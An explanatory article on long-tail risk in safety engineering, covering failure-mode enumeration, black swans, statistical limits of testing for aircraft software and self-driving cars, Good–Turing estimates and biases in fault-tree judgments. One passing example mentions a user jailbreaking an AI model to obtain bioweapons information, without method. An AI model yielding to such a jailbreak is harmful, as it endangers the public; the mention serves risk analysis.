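# Long-tail risk in safety analysis: why rare failure modes are hard for people and language models to list

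## What long-tail risk means

Long-tail risk is the danger from a large number of distinct failures, each of them rare, whose combined probability is not small. In safety engineering, analysts try to work out how an aircraft, a reactor, a self-driving car or an AI system could cause harm before it does, starting from a list of what could go wrong. Common failures are easy to list because somebody has seen them happen, but rare ones are often left out, so nobody estimates their probability or designs safeguards for them.

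### Failure modes, hazards and risk

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, such as a leak in a car's brake line or camera software that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, John Thomas gives the example of a nuclear power plant that releases radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Thomas warns against listing causes, such as "brake failure" or "hydraulic leak", as hazards. An analyst who starts from the causes that come to mind can easily overlook less obvious ones.

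A scenario is a sequence of events and conditions that leads to a failure. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes risk analysis as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the set of all triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). The same hazard can pose different levels of risk. Crossing the ocean, for example, is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner.

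Paté-Cornell (2025) still characterises risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios. A shorter formula, often used according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, multiplies an event's probability by its consequences to give an expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same expected loss as one certain death, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

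They also pointed out that a scenario is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. So the number of failure modes in a system, including the number in its long tail, depends on how finely the analyst divides them.

### Two meanings of "tail"

The long tail of a system's failure modes is the rare ones at the end of a ranking from most to least frequent. "Tail" can also refer to the severity of harm, which is heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, contrasts shark attacks with wildfires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so even the worst attacks make up a small share of all victims. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the forest ever burned, and a guess at the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

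A system can have a long tail of rare failures without a tail of severe harm, or the reverse. For example, a word processor may contain thousands of rare bugs that hurt nobody, while a dam may have only a few failure modes, one of which floods a valley.

If the probability density of a loss of size *x* falls off as 1/*x*^*k*, with *k* greater than 1 and no greater than 2, the average loss is infinite even though every single loss is finite. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines a fire insurer whose claims behave this way. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire, and it eventually eliminates 95% of fires. Its expected loss is still infinite, because the very largest fires are what make the average infinite. A commenter objected that an insurer can never owe more than the value of everything it covers, which makes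 the average finite. The poster replied that most long-tail problems come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with bounded harm, whose frequencies add up, rather than from unlimited losses. The poster made an exception for existential risk, where the size of a single event does matter most.

Writers on AI often conflate the two meanings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes long tails as "unusual or extreme events from a long tail distribution". Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, criticise self-driving car researchers for using the term "long-tail challenge" without defining it. They argue that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the difficulty is that dangerous situations are rare among a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users.

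Training adjusts a neural network by averaging corrections over many examples. Suppose only one example in a million is dangerous, and the ordinary ones add nothing but noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the correction is then at least a million times what it would be if the calculation set the ordinary examples to zero. The proof makes the idealised assumption that the size of an example's correction is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. The result also implies that a car becomes harder to improve as it gets safer, because it produces fewer dangerous examples.

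### Black swans and known rare events

Rarity is also different from surprise. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are 1 in 292,201,338, and the lottery publishes them. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in his *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable.

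Whether an event meets that description depends on what the observer knows. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the stock market crash of 1987 as an example of a tail event that a few people had identified as a danger but almost everyone else had not. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was not risky, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

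Later papers have stretched the term in different ways. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field has no comprehensive definition and argues that black swans can arise even in an unchanging world, when people misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is. *Position* (2025) calls such events inevitable in complex AI systems. It locates them in the gap between how good a plan looks in a system's internal model of the world, which leaves out severe states, and how the plan turns out in the real world. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, uses "black swan" to mean "a rare but catastrophic failure". One of its examples is a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and uses it to obtain information about bioweapons. People have discussed that possibility for years, so it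 is not a black swan in Taleb's sense.

If black swans are unforeseeable by definition, it makes no sense to ask an analyst to list them. Most long-tail failures are more ordinary, and a competent engineer could imagine almost any one of them, given a reason to think about it. They are hard to list because there are so many.

### Common and rare failures compared

Suppose a machine has 10 common failure modes, each of which strikes on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, and 100,000 rare ones, each of which strikes once in 100 million hours. For independent failures this rare, the rates simply add:

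- common modes: 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 failures per hour
- rare modes: 100,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.001 failures per hour

The machine fails 0.002 times an hour, or once every 500 hours. If engineers find and perfectly fix all ten common modes, they will halve the failure rate, to once every 1,000 hours. To halve it again, they would have to fix 50,000 more failure modes.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same point with two hypothetical self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise. A billion miles of testing will turn up each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers will fix them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The same amount of testing will turn up only 1% of them, and fixing those will increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01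 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a distribution like the second car's could defeat a simple routine of driving, failing and fixing.

Both sets of numbers are invented and illustrate how a long tail would affect a system that had one. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of the slide that applied the idea to the real world.

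How often a rare failure occurs also depends on the number of uses. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance on each use will occur about once a day in a product that people use a million times a day, and about a hundred times a day at 100 million uses. If a fleet of the machines above ran for a million hours a day in total, its rare failure modes alone would cause around 1,000 failures daily, and all but about five would involve a mode that had not yet occurred that day.

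Growth can also bring new conditions. Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxi companies are adding cities as well as vehicles and miles. *Safety Cases* concludes that developers face a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely. It proposes that they instead argue for fault tolerance, using designs in which many systems would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. That helps less if the systems are copies of one model, since the same rare input could make them all misbehave.

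### Are long tails hard because failures are numerous?

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* attributes much of the difficulty to the number of places a problem can occur. Its example is a car with 100 subsystems whose remaining problems arise from interactions among six of them, which gives 100⁶, or a trillion, possible places. That figure counts the same six subsystems repeatedly in different orders. Counting each group once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still too many for a team to fix one at a time. On this view, each problem also differs in kind from the others, so fixing one doesn't fix the rest.

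One reader disputed this in the comments, arguing that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. The reader said that cars that are safe on 99% of trips fail because the software mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one, not because of exotic six-way interactions. The poster replied that engineers with that kind of problem had not yet reached the long tail.

Another objection was that the big technology companies build complex software by shipping it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. The poster agreed, but added that this software is still full of bugs, and that its makers survive because the bugs seldom kill anyone. In some businesses, a single bug can ruin the company. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began the day with new code missing from one of its eight order-routing servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission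 found in a 2013 order that a technician had failed to copy the code to that server, where a reused setting then activated a defunct program that sent unintended orders to the market. The firm took about 45 minutes to fix the problem, which was long enough to ruin it. Still, a commenter suggested that many products only need to keep failures below some threshold to be worth using, and that ordinary testing might achieve this in some fields but not in others.

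The argument about numbers depends on whether fixes generalise. In the worked example, 100,000 rare modes would be a modest problem if each fix removed 10,000 of them. A commenter argued roughly the same about AI, saying that a system that generalises well should cope with the tail, or at least learn as it meets rare cases. The poster worried that a system's abilities might generalise well while its tendency to do what people want generalises badly.

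The evidence from self-driving cars is mixed. Koopman stresses that many dangerous cases are joint conditions, combinations of familiar circumstances that cause a failure together although none would alone. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, in which case the car should stop, let anyone cross and then go. Or the person may be a construction worker holding a portable sign, in which case the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Training on poles, people and stop signs separately does not teach a car to tell these cases apart. Koopman adds that retraining may not fix even a known failure, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained as one piece, from camera to steering, are hard to correct, but he calls this speculation.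 Liu and Feng offer more hope. They point out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which is too little time to meet most of the situations they will later face. Human drivers evidently carry lessons over to new situations, so the sheer number of rare cases is decisive only for a system that cannot do the same.

### Listing failures and estimating their probability

Enumeration means listing the failure modes, and estimation means finding the probability of a failure mode that somebody has already described. Better estimation does not add missing failure modes to the list. An engineer can run a described crash through a simulator a billion times and measure its probability precisely, but simulation, in Koopman's words, "Only tests things you have thought of".

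Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of the risks of nuclear power, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so people should worry about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a catch-all category, "other", to the end of the list. Analysts can then ask how likely "other" is. They always have some evidence, because any scenario that had already happened would be listed separately, so nothing in "other" has happened yet. Estimating this probability is a sensible way to decide how worried to be, but it does not help an engineer decide what to build, because it does not show which scenarios "other" contains.

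They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That follows only if the unlisted risk is about equally large for each option, which seems doubtful when one option is new and another has been operating for decades.

Analysts can now ask a language model to list failure modes, and how the model generates text affects what it lists. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.5,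 and 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. The model first learns to score tokens by training on raw text. Post-training then adjusts the scores using example answers and human or automated preferences, and it can concentrate the output on a few typical answers, an effect known as mode collapse. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. It measures how likely the model is to write a particular sentence about a stuck valve, not how often valves stick.

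## Why tests and accident records miss rare failures

Test logs and accident records include only failure modes that have already happened. If a failure mode occurs at a rate of *r* per hour and the system runs for *T* hours, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The machines in the worked example above had 10 common failure modes and 100,000 rare ones. In its first million hours, a fleet of them would log about 2,000 failures, with about 100 entries for each common mode. Each rare mode would have a 1% chance of appearing, so about 1,000 would be in the log, nearly always with a single entry, and about 99,000 would be missing. Over the next million hours, almost half of the failures would come from modes missing from that log.

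### The rule of three

Even a log with no failures in it puts a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). A tester can then work out how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to be only 5% likely:

- e^(−*np*) = 0.05
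- *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3 per 1,000. The 95% means that any system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. The same formulas work when *n* counts hours or miles instead of trials.

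The limit applies to all failure modes together, including those nobody has listed, so a record with no failures also limits the probability of failures in Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, "other". The limit holds only if the trials resemble real use.

The upper limit on the failure rate also falls slowly as failure-free hours accumulate. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by testing one copy of a system would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirement is not extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once,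 and each aircraft carries many such systems. At that failure rate, a 10% chance corresponds to roughly 100 million hours of flying. Even if the whole fleet flew for its full working life without a failure, its record would be 30 times too short to prove that the system met the requirement.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. When the report came out, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

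A fairly safe fleet would probably fail this test. Cars as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths, on average, in 275 million miles. Cars twice as safe would cause an average of 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of finishing without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some deaths occurred. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

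Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. A developer could show fairly quickly that its cars seldom crash, but would need a further argument to conclude that they seldom kill, because a rare failure mode can be deadly without first causing a run of minor collisions. The records that developers compare themselves with are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported.

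Cars in public service accumulate miles faster than a test fleet, but passengers and bystanders bear the risk while the developer measures it. Kalra and Paddock thought such pilot studies might be unavoidable, and suggested that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability.

### Software for aircraft and reactors

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered ways to avoid such long tests. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy under test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

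Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and use a reliability growth model, an equation that extrapolates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. To meet the target, a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 inputs in a million billion. If the program kept improving at the same pace, its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

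Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

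Redundancy works well against hardware wear, so engineers have also tried it against software bugs. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two will fail on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and use those rates to calculate the whole system's.

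The calculation assumes that versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to different programmers making similar mistakes, and partly to the fact that an input that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for another. Measuring how often versions fail together is no easier than testing the whole system. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk about 300-fold.

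They make an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes only 1.3 years of testing. Few systems that control machinery in real time receive inputs so rarely.

### What prior evidence can add

People assessing a new aircraft computer already know something about it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how much this prior knowledge helps. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief that is updated as evidence arrives.

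If an observer starts with no idea what a system's failure rate is and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should give a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) that it will run for another *t* hours without one. That probability is one half for another *t*₀ hours and one tenth for another 9*t*₀ hours. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, the system must already have run a billion hours without one.

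Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but testers can run it for only a thousand. In one example, an observer with some faith in the designers starts the test 45.8% confident that the system will last that long and ends it at the required 50%. In another, the observer starts at 49.9%. A thousand hours without failure hardly change the observer's mind, so almost all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

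One source of evidence is the developer's track record. Suppose a method has produced *n* ultra-reliable products in *n* attempts. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next attempt fails. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that someone has established that the old ones are ultra-reliable.

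Mathematical proof is another kind of evidence. Programmers can prove that a program matches its specification, but if the specification omits a dangerous situation, the program will omit it too. Bridge builders allow for errors in their models by making bridges stronger than the models require. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software rarely allows an equivalent margin because it usually fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would think of as stressful. They concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

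The certifiers of airliner software had already concluded that no available method could show that a program met a numerical limit on errors. Their guidance therefore set no such limit and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice did not establish the required safety either. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single program had to be ultra-reliable. Guidelines for British nuclear plants, for example, told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the protection.

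Computers have since become much faster. Ten thousand simulated copies, each running at 100 times normal speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on the earlier paper, accept that testing on this scale has become feasible. They argue that the main doubt is then about the test equipment, including the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle and the software are both based on the same mistaken specification, the oracle will accept the resulting wrong answers no matter how many tests are run.

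They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can prove, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when they had proposed no such number. What a tester can claim depends on the system, the budget and the level of confidence required. For example, a short program that shuts down a reactor is easier to assess than an air traffic control network. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

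### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Some of the best evidence of how rare software failures can be comes from a 1984 study by Edward Adams, an engineer at IBM. He traced several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used products to faults in the code. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, with the faults grouped by how long one user would have to run the software, on average, before encountering a given fault. The proportion of faults in each group was similar across all nine products.

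| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults in the software would each cause a failure for a single user once in 5,000 years. They were found because so many people were using the software. With 10,000 installations, such a fault appears about twice a year.

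The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the faults and cause more than half of the failures. The figures therefore do not show a long tail. IBM could have removed 97% of the failures by fixing fewer than 40% of the faults. That would have made the software about 34 times as reliable, which is enough for an office program but much less than an aircraft needs. Every remaining failure would then come from the rare groups. The table also leaves out any fault that no customer had yet encountered.

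Cobb and Mills concluded from the table that testers should pick inputs at random, in proportion to how often users will need them, rather than try to exercise every path through a program. They calculated that the random method is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures, because it finds the frequent faults first. This is good advice if all failures are about equally bad, but the method will leave a 5,000-year fault in place even if that fault can kill somebody.

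Fixing every fault is difficult because repairs can introduce new ones. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from faults introduced while fixing other failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite his work as evidence that repairs to some large systems eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better.

### How joint conditions multiply

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions that occur together. Suppose an engineer has listed 50 unusual conditions that a delivery robot might meet, such as a flooded kerb, a low battery or a dog. These conditions form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four.

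If each condition is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the robot will encounter two or more at once in about 9% of its hours. But any particular pair is present in only one hour in 10,000, and any particular triple in one hour in a million. If a single triple causes a crash, testers would need 3 million hours of driving for a 95% chance of seeing it. After 10,000 hours, they would have seen the robot handle hundreds of unusual combinations, but would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing the crash.

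Real conditions are rarely independent. Snow, ice and early darkness tend to occur together, so some triples are much more common than calculated, while any triple that includes both snow and a heatwave never occurs. Testers can also choose combinations deliberately, for instance with a covering array, which is a compact set of tests in which every pair or triple of listed conditions appears at least once. These tests still leave out any condition that nobody listed.

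### Estimating the share of failures still unseen

A log of failures contains some information about the failure modes that are missing from it. If nearly every entry is a repeat of an earlier one, the log has probably captured most of what goes wrong. If many entries are one-offs, there are probably more to come. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

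chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total failures seen

If a company has logged 200 failures, and 60 types appear only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 60/200, or 30%. Someone who has read all the reports except one chosen at random has a 30% chance of finding that the remaining report describes a type they haven't seen. The next failure is in much the same position as that remaining report.

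The formula works well on the fleet described at the start of this section. About 990 of its 2,000 logged failures would be of a type seen only once, which gives an estimate of 49.5%. The true figure is also 49.5%, because rare modes cause half of the failures and 99% of the rare modes are not yet in the log.

The 30% estimate can also give a rate. If the 200 failures occurred over 100,000 hours, the unseen modes together cause about 60 failures per 100,000 hours, or one every 1,667 hours. With a log this small, the 30% could easily be wrong by several percentage points. If the log contains no failures, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the tester has to use the rule of three instead.

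Good–Turing assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as those in the log. Repairs break this assumption. If engineers fix each mode the first time it appears, even a common mode will be in the log only once, and the formula will overestimate the remaining risk. A new software version or a change of use can make the formula underestimate the risk by adding failure modes that were not possible before. For example, if a robotaxi company has logged 200 failures in Phoenix, its estimate might be sound for the next month there but far too low for its first winter in Boston.

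The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the reports. Sorting them by exact location, weather and part number would make almost every failure unique and push the estimate towards 100%, while sorting them into just "mechanical" and "electrical" would push it to zero. Clustered reports also distort the estimate. If one storm causes 40 identical failures, they carry little more information than one, but they add 40 to the total and make the log look more complete than it is.

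A Good–Turing estimate that 30% of failures will come from unseen modes does not show whether there are three such modes or 30,000. Capture–recapture methods estimate that number from the overlap between independently compiled lists. Good–Turing also ignores severity, since it counts a scratched bumper and a fatal crash as one failure each.

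## Why people list the familiar causes

When a system is too new to have a log of failures, analysts have to list what could go wrong from their own knowledge. They tend to think of failure modes they have seen or heard about. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s and have found that people leave out many possible causes and underestimate how much they have left out.

### A car that won't start

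*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice gaps in a list of causes. A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. According to *NYTimes* (Squair, 2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, the psychologists chose fault trees because the Reactor Safety Study had relied on them.

Their tree for a car that fails to start had six branches for different kinds of cause, each listing more specific causes, and a catch-all called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed.

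| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge too low | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starter, the ignition and vandalism, and 8% to the catch-all category. Removing those three branches does not change why cars fail to start, so the catch-all share should have risen to 47%. It rose to only 14%. On the second pruned tree, it should have risen to 61% but reached only 23%.

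The figures are close to what people would have given if the missing causes did not exist. If participants had completely forgotten the removed branches and divided the 100 failures among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before, the catch-all category would have received 13% on the first pruned tree and 17% on the second. The first group, whose tree left out starter and ignition failures, gave a figure close to that 13%.

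Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as those non-experts. When they saw a pruned tree, their estimate for "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have. The mechanics certainly knew that ignition systems fail, but they did not use enough of their knowledge when the diagram left such causes out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree's branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. An analyst can therefore change how large a risk looks just by grouping the same causes differently.

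The experiment compared groups with each other, not with repair records, so it does not show whether the estimates for the full tree were accurate. It also tested estimation rather than listing, since participants had to give a number for the catch-all category without saying what was in it. To give a sensible number, though, they would have had to think of at least some of the missing causes.

### Explanations for the shortfall

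One explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. But memory also depends on how recent or vivid an event was and how much the press reported it. The word "terrorism" appeared in 19 *New York Times* headlines in the six months before September 11, 2001, and in 246 in the six months after.

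A branch labelled "ignition system" brings worn spark plugs to mind, but "all other problems" brings almost nothing to mind, so that category seems small. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that hospitality managers also underestimated the catch-all category when they judged why a restaurant might fail. They attributed this to availability and proposed having people think of extra causes before estimating, which reduced the underestimation.

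Other explanations reflect less badly on the participants. They may have assumed that whoever drew the tree was competent and would not have left out anything important. If so, their assumption was reasonable, and we can infer little from the experiment about engineers who know that a list is a first draft. The categories may also have been ambiguous. Stealing a car's battery is vandalism, but it also leaves the car without any charge, so if the vandalism branch were missing, a sensible person might put the theft under the battery branch instead of the catch-all category.

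Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied a cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and separately observed which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made the shortfall worse whenever the tree's designers could not eliminate it.

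The two remaining explanations call for different fixes. Clearer definitions would stop people from assigning a stolen battery to different categories, but would not help them remember a cause that had not occurred to them.

When people judge a category by availability, they might rely on the examples they recall or on how hard it was to recall them. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six. The first group had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they had struggled to find twelve examples and apparently took that as a sign that there were few.

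*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a similar effect with pruned fault trees. People who generated fewer reasons for a failure gave more probability to "all other problems" than people who generated more. The second group found the task harder and seem to have concluded that few other problems existed. In further experiments, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. They were also more accurate to begin with, although they still gave the catch-all category too little probability.

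This complicates Dubé-Rioux and Russo's remedy of asking for more causes. The request should help an experienced engineer, who will treat each added cause as evidence that the list was incomplete. A novice who struggles to reach a quota of ten may decide that the list is now nearly finished. The novice would then have a longer list of failure modes but a worse estimate of what is still missing.

### Support theory

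Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a mathematical account of why the description of a possibility matters in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people judge descriptions. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is its share of the total:

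*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

The theory adds that unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support. If *A* consists of *A*₁ and *A*₂, then:

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

Suppose a driver gives a support of 4 to battery trouble, 3 to fuel trouble and 1 to "all other problems". The catch-all category then has a judged probability of 1/8, or about 13%. Somebody replaces it with ignition trouble (2), starter trouble (2), vandalism (1) and "anything else" (1). Their combined support is 6, so their judged probability is 6/13, or about 46%, even though the driver has learned nothing new about cars. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main result of the pruning experiment quite closely.

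The theory predicts that people's estimates for the parts of a category will usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about the cause of a random death in the United States. The students put the probability of an unnatural death at 32%. Other students judged accidents (32%), homicide (10%) and other unnatural causes (11%) separately, which add up to 53%. For natural causes, the estimate for the whole was 58%, and the estimates for the parts added up to 73%. The gap was smaller when students estimated how many people in a hundred would die of each cause instead of the probability for one person.

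Unpacking can also make an estimate worse. Unnatural causes accounted for about 8% of deaths in mortality figures from that era. The students' estimate of 32% for the whole category was already four times that, and the total for the parts was more than six times that. Splitting a category increases its judged probability whether or not the original estimate was too low. An analyst looking for what could go wrong has good reason to split "all other problems" into as many parts as possible, but should be wary of adding up people's guesses for the parts.

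### How complete people think their lists are

Participants in the pruning experiments were given a tree that someone else had drawn. Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied people who had to produce the list themselves. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987), they asked people for ways to relieve a parking shortage at the university, combined the answers into one large set, and compared each person's list with it. Individuals typically missed many of the important options and thought their lists were more complete than they were.

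The combined set contains only options that at least one participant thought of. An option that everybody missed doesn't lower anybody's score, so this method tends to make lists look more complete than they are.

Thomas Mehle, one of Gettys's colleagues, obtained a similar result when people diagnosed car trouble instead of solving a parking shortage. In *Hypothesis Generation in an Automobile Malfunction Inference Task* (1982), he gave mechanics and novices the symptoms of a faulty car and asked what might have caused them. Both groups produced incomplete lists and overestimated how complete those lists were.

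The overconfidence makes sense if people use the same memory search to write a list and to check it. When an engineer has listed eight causes and cannot think of a ninth, it feels the same whether there is no ninth cause or the engineer just cannot recall it.

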